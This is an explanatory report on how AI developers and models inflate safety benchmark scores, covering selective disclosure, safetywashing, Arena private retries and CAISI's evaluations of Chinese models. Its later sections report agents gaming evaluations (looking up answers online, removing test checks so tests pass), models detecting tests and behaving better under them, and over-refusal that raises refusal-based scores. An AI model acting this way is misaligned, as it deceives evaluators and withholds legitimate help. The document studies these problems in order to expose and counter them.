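According to *Disclosure Games with Large Evidence Spaces* (2019), the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom separately showed in 1981 that a seller who can prove any true claim ends up voluntarily revealing everything, including unflattering facts.

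Suppose each developer knows its model's safety score, which is equally likely to fall anywhere from 0 to 100. It can publish the score or stay silent, but it cannot lie, and buyers pay a price equal to the score they expect. If everyone stayed silent, buyers would expect 50, so every developer with a score above 50 would gain by publishing. Buyers would then expect 25 from the rest, developers above 25 would publish, and so on down to 0. Economists call this unravelling, and it happens because buyers come to assume the worst of any developer that stays silent.

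Now suppose that publishing costs 10 points, for staff time, computing and help to competitors. When everyone is silent, buyers expect 50, and only developers above 60 gain by publishing. The silent group then averages 30, so developers above 40 publish. Its average drops to 20, and those above 30 publish. To find where this stops, take a developer exactly at the cut-off *t*. It earns *t* − 10 by publishing and *t*/2, the average of everyone below the cut-off, by staying silent:

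*t* − 10 = *t*/2, so *t* = 20

Developers who score below 20 don't publish their results, and buyers pay each of them 10. The cut-off is twice the cost of publishing, so at a cost of 50 it reaches 100 and nobody publishes.

*Random Disclosure Costs* (2026) gives a more general condition for costs to prevent full disclosure. Some sellers must get less from publishing, after the cost, than they would get by staying silent if buyers then assumed they were the worst on the market. A developer of quality 5 meets the condition here, because it would get −5 by publishing and at least 0 by staying silent.

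Cost alone is a poor explanation for the AI Index table, where 92% of the responsible-AI cells are empty. In this model, a publishing cost of 10 points out of 100 leads a fifth of developers not to publish, and the cost would have to be 46 points to produce 92%. A cost that high is hard to believe for a test like HarmBench, which has 410 harmful requests.

### A choice of many benchmarks

*Disclosure Games with Large Evidence Spaces* notes that unravelling also fails when buyers are unsure how much evidence the seller holds and the seller cannot prove that it has none. A missing StrongREJECT score could mean that the model did badly, that the developer thought the test was flawed, or that nobody ran it.

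Erlei, Cau and colleagues (2026) argue similarly in *When Life Gives You AI* that suppliers in AI markets can highlight favourable benchmarks and say little about safety risks, but they do not model the choice of benchmark. The two calculations below illustrate the theory and do not come from a published study of AI benchmarks.

The first has one benchmark and no cost of publishing. Half the developers have run the test, and buyers cannot tell which half. The silent group now contains untested models, which average 50, as well as models with poor results. A developer with a score publishes it only if it beats what buyers expect from silence, so the cut-off is the average quality of the silent group:

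*t* = (0.5 × 50 + 0.5 × *t*/100 × *t*/2) / (0.5 + 0.5 × *t*/100)

The cut-off score is about 41. Developers who score below it hide their results, because buyers cannot penalise them without also penalising developers who never ran the test. The cut-off is still 24 if only one developer in ten has not run the test, and it rises to 49 if nine in ten have not. A missing score therefore does a developer little harm when most of the scores in a table are missing.

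In the second calculation, each developer has run ten benchmarks and publishes only its best score. Suppose the ten scores are unrelated, and each is equally likely to fall anywhere from 0 to 100. The best of ten then averages 100 × 10/11, or about 91, although the typical model averages 50 over all ten. A buyer who knows how the scores were selected can correct for this. The nine hidden scores lie below the published score *m* and average *m*/2, so the expected average of all ten is (*m* + 9 × *m*/2)/10, or 0.55*m*. A published 91 therefore corresponds to an average of about 50. The correction removes the upward bias, but the buyer still doesn't know the nine hidden scores, and models that advertise 95 and 85 differ by only 5.5 points in expected average.

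Real safety scores are partly related, which makes the effect smaller, but they agree less than the word "safety" suggests. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) compared the same 18 models on three tests for AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks with software tools. AgentHarm tests whether the agent will carry out harmful tasks, InjecAgent tests whether it obeys malicious instructions hidden in what it reads, and R-Judge tests whether it can tell safe from unsafe behaviour in records of other agents' work.

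Meta and OpenAI could each truthfully advertise a first place on a safety benchmark. Meta's small model Llama-3.1-8B came first on AgentHarm, with 0.89 out of 1, but last at recognising harmless records in R-Judge, with 0.04. OpenAI's GPT-4.1-nano came first on InjecAgent and thirteenth on AgentHarm. Llama's first place might be partly due to its limited ability, because AgentHarm counts it as safe when an agent attempts a harmful task and fails. *DeepSight* (2026), which tested 14 models on nine severe risks, similarly found that models with a low overall rank could excel on individual risks.

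Developers can also choose among the scores that a single benchmark produces. R-Judge's headline score is F1, which combines precision (the share of "unsafe" verdicts that are right) with recall (the share of unsafe records that the model catches). Because about 52.7% of the records are unsafe, a program that always answered "unsafe" would have a precision of 0.527 and a recall of 1, which gives an F1 of 2 × 0.527/1.527, or 0.69. Five of the 21 models that Wang and colleagues tested scored lower, although all five could distinguish safe from unsafe records to some degree. The program that always answered "unsafe" would score only 0.5 on balanced accuracy, the average of the success rates on safe and unsafe records.

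Test conditions also affect safety ratings. On AILuminate, a safety benchmark from the consortium MLCommons, several leading models earned "Very Good" or "Good" ratings in normal use, according to Stanford HAI. All the models tested did worse when testers used jailbreaks to try to get unsafe answers. A developer could truthfully report only the normal-use rating and omit the worse result.

Selective disclosure seems to be common in other markets. Erlei and colleagues cite research on food labels in which makers of healthier products volunteered nutritional information and makers of less healthy ones often did not. Demand shifted once labels became mandatory. But compulsory reporting can also backfire. Public report cards changed how hospitals and doctors behaved, and also led some to be selective about which patients they treated, much as a developer might choose easier test conditions.

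Partial information can still help buyers. Erlei and colleagues ran an experiment in which people could hand tasks to any of ten AI systems, some of them poor. People who saw each system's accuracy, but not a second measure of its quality, did better than people who saw neither, largely because they avoided the poor systems. The advantage shrank when most systems were poor. The experimenters chose which measure to show, so the result may not hold when sellers choose the measure that makes their systems look best.

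The calculations suggest that buyers would gain most from knowing which tests a developer has run. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* recommends that developers announce in advance which results would indicate a substantial rise in risk. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) proposes making selective disclosure harder by requiring a model's documentation to agree with its usage policy and licence, and by adding outside audits.

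Outsiders can also run the benchmarks that developers leave unreported, and for safety they often do. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) gathered about 102,000 published results. Scores reported only by the model's developer made up 15.1% of the record for agent benchmarks and 0.8% for safety benchmarks. Across all subjects, 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs had a single source, either the developer or an outsider, so readers can rarely check one against the other. In 52% of the 181 cases where several organisations had reported the same measure, their scores differed by more than the study's 5% threshold.

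### Safetywashing

A developer can also choose a benchmark on which any strong model does well. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) defines its title term as presenting general improvements in capability as progress on safety, and measures how many benchmarks make this possible.

They collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 capability benchmarks. They then used principal component analysis, which finds the weighted combination of scores on which the models differ most, to give each model a single capability score. This score captured about 71% of the variation in the benchmark results. Finally, they calculated the correlation between the models' capability ranking and their ranking on each safety benchmark. A correlation of 1 means the two rankings are identical, 0 means they are unrelated, and −1 means one is the reverse of the other. On every safety benchmark, a higher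 score meant a safer model.

| Safety benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Knowledge of everyday moral norms | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoidance of popular misconceptions | 0.81 |
| BBQ, questions with enough context | Bias | 0.77 |
| BBQ, questions without enough context | Bias | −0.37 |
| Three kinds of jailbreak | Refusal of harmful requests under attack | −0.28 to −0.43 |
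| Sycophancy | Resistance to echoing the user's opinion | −0.67 |
| WMDP | Lack of knowledge useful for weapons and cyberattacks | −0.81 to −0.88 |

Ren and colleagues concluded that around half of the safety benchmarks they studied closely tracked capability. For comparison, the capability benchmarks correlated with one another at 0.68 on average. A developer could raise its ETHICS or TruthfulQA score by training a larger model, without doing any work on safety. A stronger model knows more about pathogens and so scores worse on WMDP, which gives its developer a reason to keep that result private.

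Some questions in BBQ, a benchmark for social bias, lack the information needed to answer them, and a biased model fills the gap with a stereotype. For comparison, BBQ also includes questions that supply the information. According to Ren and colleagues, Google DeepMind nevertheless presented results on this second kind as a measure of safety. A tick in the AI Index's BBQ row does not show which kind of question a developer's results cover.

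The correlations show that developers had an opportunity to mislead. The paper lists motives, such as public relations, attracting grants and a habit of treating anything from a safety team as safety research, but does not test them. The Google DeepMind example shows that a metric was unsuitable, not that anyone intended to deceive. The sample ranged from a tiny model to some of the strongest open models of its time, and a range that wide tends to produce strong correlations. Several of the paper's authors had also helped build HarmBench, which supplied the jailbreak results, so they had an interest in which tests looked sound.

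Later studies found no single relationship between capability and safety. *LPS-Bench* (2026), which gives agents long tasks on a computer, found that stronger models generally behaved more safely, although it excluded runs where the agent failed to carry out the task. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) reviewed 40 benchmarks and noted several on which more capable models were easier to attack or misbehaved more.

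Wang and colleagues found that the correlation between capability and safety scores can depend on the measure and the sample. On R-Judge, capability (measured by a test of general knowledge) had a correlation of 0.71 with balanced accuracy but only 0.16 with the share of harmless records that models recognised as harmless. They also put models in fictional situations that tempted them to blackmail someone or leak secrets. Among the first 21 models, the more capable ones tended to behave worse, with a correlation of −0.44, but among 19 models added later the correlation was 0.07. The samples are too small to show whether newer models differ.

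The same study contains evidence that developers' choices matter. After adjustment for capability, the developer's identity accounted for about 34% of the variation in models' rankings on the blackmail and leaking test, and 57% on a jailbreak-resistance test. Models of similar capability can therefore differ considerably in safety, which suggests that not every safety score is just a measure of capability.

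An October 2026 comparison on *HEARSAYBENCH* (2026), which tests how models deal with human rights in concrete situations, includes more recent models. GPT-6.1 Sol had the highest capability score of the 15 models, by 0.54 points, but its average score for avoiding harm was barely above that of Kimi K2.6, whose capability score was 1.06 points lower. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scored 0.71 points higher than Claude Sonnet 4.6 on capability but 0.09 points lower on avoiding harm. A developer could not have used this benchmark to present a more capable model as a safer one.

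### Alarming results as publicity

A safety finding that alarms a regulator may impress an investor, whereas the theory of disclosure assumes that everyone agrees on which results are bad. Leicht's essay *The AI Eval Political Economy*, written around the release of OpenAI's o1 model, argues that frightening results about what models can do often help their developers. A model that can plan a deception or assist a cyberattack must be powerful, which supports OpenAI's claim to be approaching human-level AI. Developers can promote such findings by choosing what access to give evaluators and which results to feature in system cards. Headlines help too, since journalists pay little attention to the difference between a model that misbehaves in 1% of trials and one that does so in half.

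Leicht treats the benefit to OpenAI as obvious and offers no data. There are reasons to doubt that this benefit is the main motive. High scores for hacking or weapons knowledge can bring official scrutiny, and Reuel and colleagues found that companies were anxious to avoid embarrassment, although on other subjects. The AI Index table also fits the theory badly. Four of its nine responsible-AI benchmarks measure abilities that sound alarming, namely Cybench, WMDP, and two tests of whether a model can manipulate another party, MakeMePay and MakeMeSay. Developers filled at most four of the 28 cells for these benchmarks. They may instead have published alarming results from their own tests, which the table does not include.

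The publicity theory is also hard to refute, because a critic can call an alarming result marketing if the developer publishes it and concealment if the developer withholds it. If readers dismissed every warning as advertising, developers would have one more reason to withhold bad results. A better test of the theory would compare the results a developer featured with the results of every evaluation it ran.

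Leicht is more worried about the effect on evaluators. If alarming results show that a model is dangerous, releasing it is a scandal and evaluators should say so. Leicht thought the results for models of the time pointed only to a trend, in which case the drama is excessive and sceptics will remember it when a serious warning comes. Leicht wants evaluations to end in a clear recommendation, anywhere from no release to unrestricted release, and to state whether the concern is about the present model or later ones.

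## How developers and their models inflate benchmark scores

A developer that has decided to publish a score can still inflate it by testing many versions and keeping the best result, training on test questions it already knows, making the model refuse almost everything, or choosing favourable test conditions. AI agents also inflate scores without being asked, for example by finding the answers online.

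### Private retries

Most of the evidence about private retries comes from Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, a public website that ranks models by popular vote. A visitor types a prompt, reads answers from two unnamed models and picks the better one. Arena converts the votes into scores with the Bradley-Terry model, a formula that estimates each competitor's strength from who beat whom. The site measures which answers people like, not which are safe, but unreported attempts can inflate scores on any benchmark that allows them.

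In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) audited two million of these contests, covering 243 models from 42 developers. To look for unreleased models, they collected about 5,800 contests from the site between January and March 2025. They found that Meta had 27 private variants in testing shortly before it released Llama 4, Google had 10, the startup Reka had one and academic laboratories had none. Meta had another 16 on Arena's separate leaderboard for images. Developers saw the private results, but Arena published only the score of the version they released.

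Picking the best score from many variants inflates the result even if all the variants are equally good. Suppose each measured score is the true score plus normally distributed noise with standard deviation *s*, because the number of votes is limited. A single score then has a 2.3% chance of being at least 2*s* too high. With 27 variants, the chance that at least one score is that far above the truth is 1 − 0.9772²⁷, or about 46%, and the best score is on average about 2*s* too high.

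Singh and colleagues tested how much scores vary by chance by submitting two identical copies of a model from Cohere, the company where many of them work. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, with margins of error of about 21 points, and four other models ranked between them on the leaderboard. If these are the usual 95% margins, the standard error of each score, *s*, is about 11 points.

| Variants tested | Average excess of the best score | Excess if *s* = 11 | Excess after an equal number of fresh votes |
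|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56*s* | 6 points | 3 points |
| 10 | 1.54*s* | 17 points | 8 points |
| 27 | 2.00*s* | 22 points | 11 points |
| 50 | 2.25*s* | 25 points | 12 points |

The last column assumes that the released model collects as many votes after release as it did in testing. Those later votes did not affect which model was selected, so they are unbiased and halve the excess.

Arena replied that the two copies' scores differed only by ordinary noise, since their margins of error overlapped. It was right, because identical models would end up 17 or more points apart about a quarter of the time. But a developer that can choose among 27 results can raise its score through ordinary noise alone. Arena estimated the real advantage at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, close to the table's 12, and said it shrinks to zero as new votes arrive.

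Singh and colleagues claimed a larger effect from a simulation. Their main text gives a gain of about 50 points for 20 variants, but a summary box gives about 100 points for 10. These gains require a spread (*s*) of about 27 and 65, so they cannot both describe the same simulation. Arena objected that the researchers had chosen the spread arbitrarily. But real variants do differ in quality, which widens the spread. For example, two versions of a larger Cohere model scored 1,097 and 1,059. Arena sees nothing wrong with the part of the gain that comes from real differences in quality, because a good benchmark should help developers find their best model.

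The same arithmetic applies to safety tests. If a model gives unsafe responses to 6% of prompts in the long run, it will average 12 on a 200-prompt benchmark. A developer that tests 27 equally safe versions and reports only the best will, on average, report about 6 unsafe responses, or 3%. This halves the published rate without making the model safer, and a reader who sees only that score cannot tell how many versions the developer tested.

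The two sides also disagree about whether Arena favoured large companies. Singh and colleagues inferred from the uneven counts that only some developers knew about private testing. Arena replied that it had published its policy in March 2024, that any developer could submit variants if there was capacity, and that it had helped Cohere test nine unreleased models since January 2025. Both sides have a stake, since Cohere's models compete on the leaderboard and Arena relies on developers to supply models.

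The counts do not show why Meta tested so many variants, and Singh and colleagues accept that there are valid reasons for private testing. The evidence of intent is stronger for Llama 4's published results. Willison (2025) quotes Arena's statement that the version on its leaderboard was "a customized model to optimize for human preference", and that Meta should have made this clearer. Arena attributed the problem to Meta's interpretation of Arena's policy. Slashdot's *Results Were Fudged* reports that Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, told the Financial Times that the team "used different models for different benchmarks to give better results". This is a different practice from private retries. The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do* reports that LeCun was leaving to start his own company, so he may have had reasons to criticise Meta, but few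 senior insiders have made such an admission in public.

Arena has since tightened its rules. Under its *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, a score from private testing stays "preliminary" until the released model has collected enough fresh votes. A developer that previews a model on the site must also confirm in writing that the public version will be identical. These rules address the statistical bias and the risk of another Llama 4 episode. But developers can still test several variants and keep the results private. This was Willison's main complaint, because outsiders never learn how many weak versions came before the good one.

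### Training towards known questions

A developer can also train its model on the kind of question it expects in the test. Singh and colleagues measured how much this could help by training versions of one model on the same amount of data, with different shares taken from Arena. The share of comparisons the model won on ArenaHard, a fixed set of Arena-style questions, rose from 23.5% with no Arena data to 49.9% with 70% Arena data, but it improved little on other tasks. Arena pointed out that ArenaHard has only 500 questions and uses a language model as judge, so the experiment does not show the same gain on the live site. Singh and colleagues counter that ArenaHard and the live site agree closely, with a correlation of 98.6%.

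The largest developers have the most opportunity to train this way. Singh and colleagues estimate that Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of Arena's data, while 83 open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, together received 29.7%. The experiment shows what a company could gain from that data, but not that any company used it.

Safety benchmarks are vulnerable in the same way, because the prompts in well-known ones like HarmBench and AdvBench are public. A model trained to refuse those exact prompts should do worse when someone asks for the same thing in other words. Zhou, Yao and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity*, using 370 harmful requests from the two benchmarks. They gave five models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, each request in its original form and in four other wordings,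 some in Chinese.

Rewording the requests made little difference on average. Across the five models, the original wording led to unsafe answers 12.4% of the time, and the reworded versions did so between 7.9% and 12.5% of the time. Only six of the 20 comparisons between a model's original and reworded results were statistically significant, and in most of those the model gave fewer unsafe answers to the reworded requests. This is evidence against the suspicion that these developers had trained their models on the benchmark's exact wording, although the models are now old.

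Individual requests were much less stable. Between 5.4% and 13.0% of the 370 requests, depending on the model, got a safe answer in the original wording and an unsafe one in at least one other. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, 14.9% of requests got an unsafe answer in the original wording, and 27.8% got one in at least one of the five wordings. Random variation does not explain this, because no safety label changed when the researchers gave two of the models the original wording five times. The average is a reasonable estimate of the risk from an ordinary user, who asks once, but a score based on one wording understates the risk from someone determined to get a harmful answer, who can keep rephrasing.

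Benchmarks sometimes contain cues that reveal the correct answer. Barrios and Barrios (2026), in *What Does a Safety Label Measure?*, audited benchmarks that show a model a photograph and test whether it notices a danger, such as a user asking for camera settings to photograph trains while standing on the track. In the chat portion of MSSBench, the unsafe photographs tended to be larger. A rule that labelled any image with a side longer than 640 pixels "unsafe" was right 82.3% of the time. It beat four of seven commercial models, tied with two, and lost only to Claude Opus 5.5.

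Barrios and Barrios then built a corrected version on which the size rule does no better than guessing. If the commercial models had relied on image size, their scores should have fallen on this version. Claude Opus 5.5's score rose from 88.4% to 92.0%, Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 stayed at 81.8%, and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash moved from 79.2% to 79.5%. The flaw makes the original scores hard to interpret, but these results show no sign that the three models exploited it.

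A company's unpublished questions can reveal a gap between models that public ones hide. LatchBio's *Surfacing Benchmark-Maxxing in Kimi-K3* reports that Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, matched GPT-5.6 and Claude Mythos on public coding benchmarks but performed at about the level of the older Claude Opus 4.6 on nearly all of LatchBio's biology benchmarks. Moonshot may have trained K3 towards the coding tests, or K3 may simply be weaker at biology. The first explanation has some support, because K3's reasoning across 2,544 runs kept referring to a "grader" even when there was none.

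### Refusing too much

On a benchmark made up only of harmful requests, a model that refuses everything gets a perfect score. To detect this, an evaluator adds harmless requests that resemble the harmful ones and calculates Youden's J:

J = share of harmful requests refused − share of harmless requests refused

Suppose model A refuses 95 of 100 harmful requests and 90 of 100 harmless ones, while model B refuses 80 and 10. A ranks as safer if only refusals of harmful requests count. But J, the difference between the two refusal rates, is 0.05 for A and 0.70 for B, which means A barely distinguishes harmful requests from harmless ones.

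*RefusalBench* (2026) found real cases of this with requests about biological research. Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.6 had the highest refusal rate of the models tested and a J close to zero. Grok 4.20 refused roughly half as often as Claude Opus 4.7 but had a higher J. *RefusalBench* notes that developers and academics have mostly reported overall refusal rates without measuring whether models refuse the right requests.

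Refusal rates can also make a helpful model look dangerous. Zhou and colleagues found that Gemini 2.5 Pro refused 71.4% of harmful requests in their original wording and gave unsafe answers to 14.9%. It answered the remaining 13.7% without giving anything useful to a wrongdoer. A developer could replace these harmless answers with refusals and raise the refusal rate by up to 13.7 percentage points, which would make the product worse and no safer.

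None of this shows that a developer trained its model to refuse in order to raise its benchmark score. Caution about biology could come from the developer's fear of a scandal or from training that rewarded refusals too much. Even so, over-caution improves a model's score wherever refusal rate is the headline number.

### Test conditions

The same model can earn different scores on the same questions, depending on how an evaluator runs the test. The evaluator chooses the instructions, the answer length, the number of tokens (pieces of text) the model may use, and the scaffold, which is the software that lets a model use tools and work in repeated steps. Zhou and colleagues cut off every answer at 256 tokens, less than a page of text. A model that gives a warning first and harmful detail later might pass under that limit but fail under a longer one.

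Flawed tasks also affect scores. Wang and colleagues found in an automated audit that removing flawed tasks raised average performance by 9.9% on SWE-bench Verified and by 9.6% on Terminal-Bench 2, which tests command-line work, and changed the ranking of models. In safety benchmarks, 51% of the problems were in the scoring, such as an unreliable AI judge or a rubric that missed valid answers. Two evaluators could therefore get different safety scores from identical answers.

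Evaluators do not always realise that their conditions differ. CAISI ran SWE-bench Verified with internet access while other evaluators ran it without. The benchmark's documentation gave no clear instruction on this, and CAISI discovered the difference only by reading the others' published logs. Honest evaluators can therefore publish scores that look comparable but are not, and a developer that wanted a flattering comparison could pass off a deliberate mismatch as the same mistake.

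Publishing all the settings makes such differences visible. For its evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, CAISI published the scaffold and the token budgets, which were 500,000 weighted tokens for SWE-bench Verified and a million for two other benchmarks. It also reproduced the result DeepSeek had reported on a science benchmark to check that it had set up the model correctly.

### Agents that find the answers

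AI agents can raise their own scores by solving a task in a way its designers did not intend. In late 2025 Hamin and Edelman, in *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, reported what CAISI found when it searched its old test logs for such cases. They say a model cheats when it exploits a gap between what a task should measure and how the evaluator built it. This definition concerns the effect on the measurement, regardless of motive.

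One of the tests was Cybench, a set of 40 tasks from hacking competitions in which the model has to find a secret string called a flag. Competitors often publish their solutions afterwards. CAISI found three runs in which GPT-5 solved a task by finding its solution or flag online, and one in which o3, an older OpenAI model, did the same. It found no successful cases among the other models, which included Claude Opus 4 and DeepSeek's R1.

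| Benchmark | What the models did | Share of all runs with a pass by cheating (at least) |
|---|---|---|
| Cybench | Found answers online | 0.3% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Looked up later versions of the code | 0.1% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Removed checks so that the tests would pass | 0.2% |
| CVE-Bench (CAISI's private version) | Produced the required effect without using the software flaw under test | 4.8% |

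The effect on average scores was small except on CVE-Bench, where several models found loopholes in the same tasks. Failed attempts were far more common. Every model in CAISI's analysis tried to guess a Cybench flag on at least one task, but none succeeded.

A final score does not show how a model passed, so CAISI searched the logs to find these cases. It had other language models check each log against a list of known ways to cheat. People then reviewed every successful case it reported.

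The evaluator, CAISI, was partly at fault. It had not told the models that they could not look up Cybench answers, so GPT-5 broke no written rule by doing so. In another case, agents found an answer that someone had left in a settings file by mistake. There is also no sign that OpenAI wanted GPT-5 to look up answers, and it had a reason not to, because high hacking scores attract official scrutiny.

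CAISI responded by running its coding tests entirely offline and limiting internet access in its cyber tests to software installation and a list of approved websites. It also rewrote its instructions, and the new CVE-Bench rules let a model read the target's source code, as a human researcher normally would, but count an attempt as a failure if the model gets the result without using the specified flaw. Real attackers can use the whole internet, so tests that restrict access may understate how much a model can help them.

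The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found the same behaviour in newer models. In AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, an automated monitor searched the logs of cyber tests for actions outside a task's scope or against its rules. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that all five models, from OpenAI and Anthropic, attempted such actions, GPT-5.4 in 14.1% of runs. Cheating rates did not consistently rise or fall with capability, which the institute takes as a sign that training methods matter a great deal.

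The institute uses the word "cheating" without implying an intention to deceive. When the institute asked the models about their attempts, the models called them wrong less than half the time, and some of their answers may reflect a real misunderstanding of the rules. Their written reasoning often did not mention the cheating. The institute therefore reviews logs by hand before it publishes a capability result. It says that, to the best of its knowledge, no undetected cheating has inflated its published figures. Cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol, however, significantly affected METR's evaluation of that model.

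### Models that recognise a test

A safety score can also be too high because the model behaves better when it detects signs of a test. Researchers call this evaluation awareness. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) tested whether 12 models could tell records of tests from records of real use. It measured this by AUROC, the chance that a model rates a random test as more test-like than a random real conversation, where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. Scores ranged from 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.89 for Claude Opus 4.6. The newest model scored highest in each of the three American companies' model families.

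A model may be able to recognise a test without bringing it up unprompted. In June 2026 the Singapore company Neo Research tested models with fictional scenarios that threatened their goals or continued operation. According to The Next Web's *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests*, Claude Opus 4.5 scored nearly 80% for test awareness, Kimi K2.6 60%, Zhipu's GLM 5.1 39% and DeepSeek V4 Pro 17%. Chow (2026), in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests*, reports that the Chinese models had started near zero only months before.

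These percentages depend heavily on the test. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models* (2026) used less dramatic tasks and found rates below 5% in every condition for 11 of 15 models, with Kimi K2.6 among the exceptions. In *SayDo* (2026), where models controlling robots receive dangerous requests, models with visible reasoning wrote that they might be in a test in 19% of single exchanges and 6% of longer simulations. Most of these cases came from the Chinese model DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. Summaries of Claude Fable 5.2's reasoning contained no such remarks, but summaries may omit them.

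Evidence conflicts on how much a model's awareness of being tested inflates its safety score. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of the *SayDo* episodes where it suspected a test and 39% of those where it did not. This correlation doesn't show that suspicion caused the safer behaviour, because more obvious dangers may also look more like tests. Bharadwaj summarises work in which Goodfire, an AI research company, and the UK institute found that stated awareness raised measured safety in newer open-weight models. *Verbalised evaluation awareness in language models* compared answers with and without stated awareness in eight open-weight models and found only small differences. None of these studies shows that a developer trained a model to behave well only under test.

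A test can become unusable if the model recognises it. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) mentions an outside evaluator that declined to issue an alignment assessment because the model appeared to recognise the evaluation.

### Defences and what they cost in openness

Held-out tests are the strongest protection against training on the questions, but auditors can't read the questions and scoring rules, as Wang and colleagues did, unless the owner gives them access. CAISI suggests publishing the logs for a representative part of a benchmark and keeping the rest private, which lets outsiders check the method but not every question.

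Audits of logs reveal cheating that isn't visible in a final score, and they work best when the logs are public. After SWE-bench users discovered that agents could find later fixes in a project's history, they used published logs to work out which results were affected. But published logs expose questions and answers that later models may train on, and some contain commercial secrets. Reviewing logs also takes time, and the UK institute warns that pressure for faster releases may leave evaluators too little.

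Pre-commitment is the best answer to private retries. Singh and colleagues want Arena to publish every variant's score permanently and to limit each developer to a few private variants at a time, such as three. Readers would then know the number of attempts, which they need for the correction in the table above. But the policy would also expose unfinished models to competitors, so developers might stop submitting them. Researchers who pre-commit mostly risk embarrassment. Barrios and Barrios fixed their procedures and expected results in advance, then had to report the expectations that failed.

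Adding new questions makes memorising old ones less useful, and a live site such as Arena receives new questions every day. But Arena shares conversations with the developers of the unreleased models it tests, so these questions can soon become training material. Replacing questions also makes old and new scores harder to compare, and a smaller set of clean questions gives less precise scores. The corrected MSSBench test has only 88 pairs of scenes, too few to distinguish models whose scores are within 4.5 points of each other.

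To address test awareness, Anthropic has rewritten its simulated scenarios to remove signs that they are tests. Real conversations would be the most realistic material, but publishing them freely would expose the people who took part.

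## How the US government's choice of tests shaped its verdicts on Chinese models

CAISI, the US testing centre, has compared Chinese open-weight models with American ones in a series of reports that detail which tests it ran, under what conditions, and how it combined the results. President Trump's AI Action Plan directs CAISI to evaluate frontier models from China and publish the results, according to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*.

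The first report, in September 2025, covered three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. The next three covered Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking (December 2025), DeepSeek V4 Pro (May 2026) and GLM-5.2 from Z.ai, formerly Zhipu (July 2026). Each time, CAISI concluded that the best Chinese model trailed the best American ones. The size of the gap depended heavily on the tests, and CAISI changed most of them over the four reports.

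### Which tests entered and left

The table shows CAISI's capability tests, including 11 of the 13 it ran for September 2025. Tom's Hardware's *U.S. Commerce Sec. Lutnick says American AI dominates DeepSeek* lists several of them.

| Benchmark | Subject | Questions | DeepSeek, Sept 2025 | Kimi K2 Thinking, Dec 2025 | V4 Pro, May 2026 | GLM-5.2, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | Software | Public | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
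| GPQA | Science | Public | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| SMT 2025 | Mathematics | Public | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 | Mathematics | Public | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| PUMaC 2024 | Mathematics | Public | Yes | – | Yes | Yes |
| MMLU-Pro and MMMLU | Knowledge | Public | Yes | Yes | – | – |
| Cybench | Hacking | Public | Yes | Yes | – | – |
| CVE-Bench | Hacking | CAISI's private version | Yes | Yes | – | – |
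| Breakpoint | Software | Public | Yes | – | – | – |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Knowledge | Public | Yes | – | – | – |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Hacking | Public | – | – | Yes | Yes |
| FrontierScience | Science | Public | – | – | Yes | Yes |
| PortBench | Software | Private | – | – | Yes | Yes |
| ARC-AGI-2, semi-private set | Abstract reasoning | Private | – | – | Yes | – |
| ExploitBench | Hacking | Public | – | – | – | Yes |

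Some tests could no longer rank the models because all of them scored about equally well. In the December report, CAISI (2025) gave MMLU-Pro scores for seven models, all between 85.5% and 90.2%. By May 2026, every model in the main comparison also scored at least 90% on the mathematics contests, but CAISI kept those tests. That choice helped the Chinese models, because mathematics was their strongest subject.

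ARC-AGI-2 had the opposite effect. It was the only test of abstract reasoning in the May report, and V4 Pro scored 46% on it, against 79% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) dropped the test and stopped covering abstract reasoning, without giving a reason. It also added ExploitBench, which measures how far a model can turn a known software flaw into a working attack. Retired tests still affect the results, because CAISI uses six of them to calculate its trend charts.

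The safety tests changed even more. In September 2025 CAISI tested resistance to hijacking and jailbreaks, and whether models repeated Chinese Communist Party narratives. The December report kept only a test of censorship, and the May report had no safety tests. In July CAISI used three private tests, one of resistance to hijacking and two of whether models refused to help with hacking and biology. It no longer included the narrative test, and Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House committee that studies the Chinese Communist Party, complained about this to the Commerce Secretary.

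### How CAISI turns results into one score

CAISI combines the capability tests with item response theory, which examiners developed to compare pupils and exam questions. CAISI (2026) treats each model as a pupil and each benchmark task as a question. A model has an ability θ, a task has a difficulty δ, and the chance that the model solves the task is

p = σ(θ − δ) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θ − δ)))

A model whose ability (θ) equals a task's difficulty (δ) solves it half the time. CAISI chooses the values of θ and δ that best fit all the results, giving equal weight to each subject and to each test within a subject.

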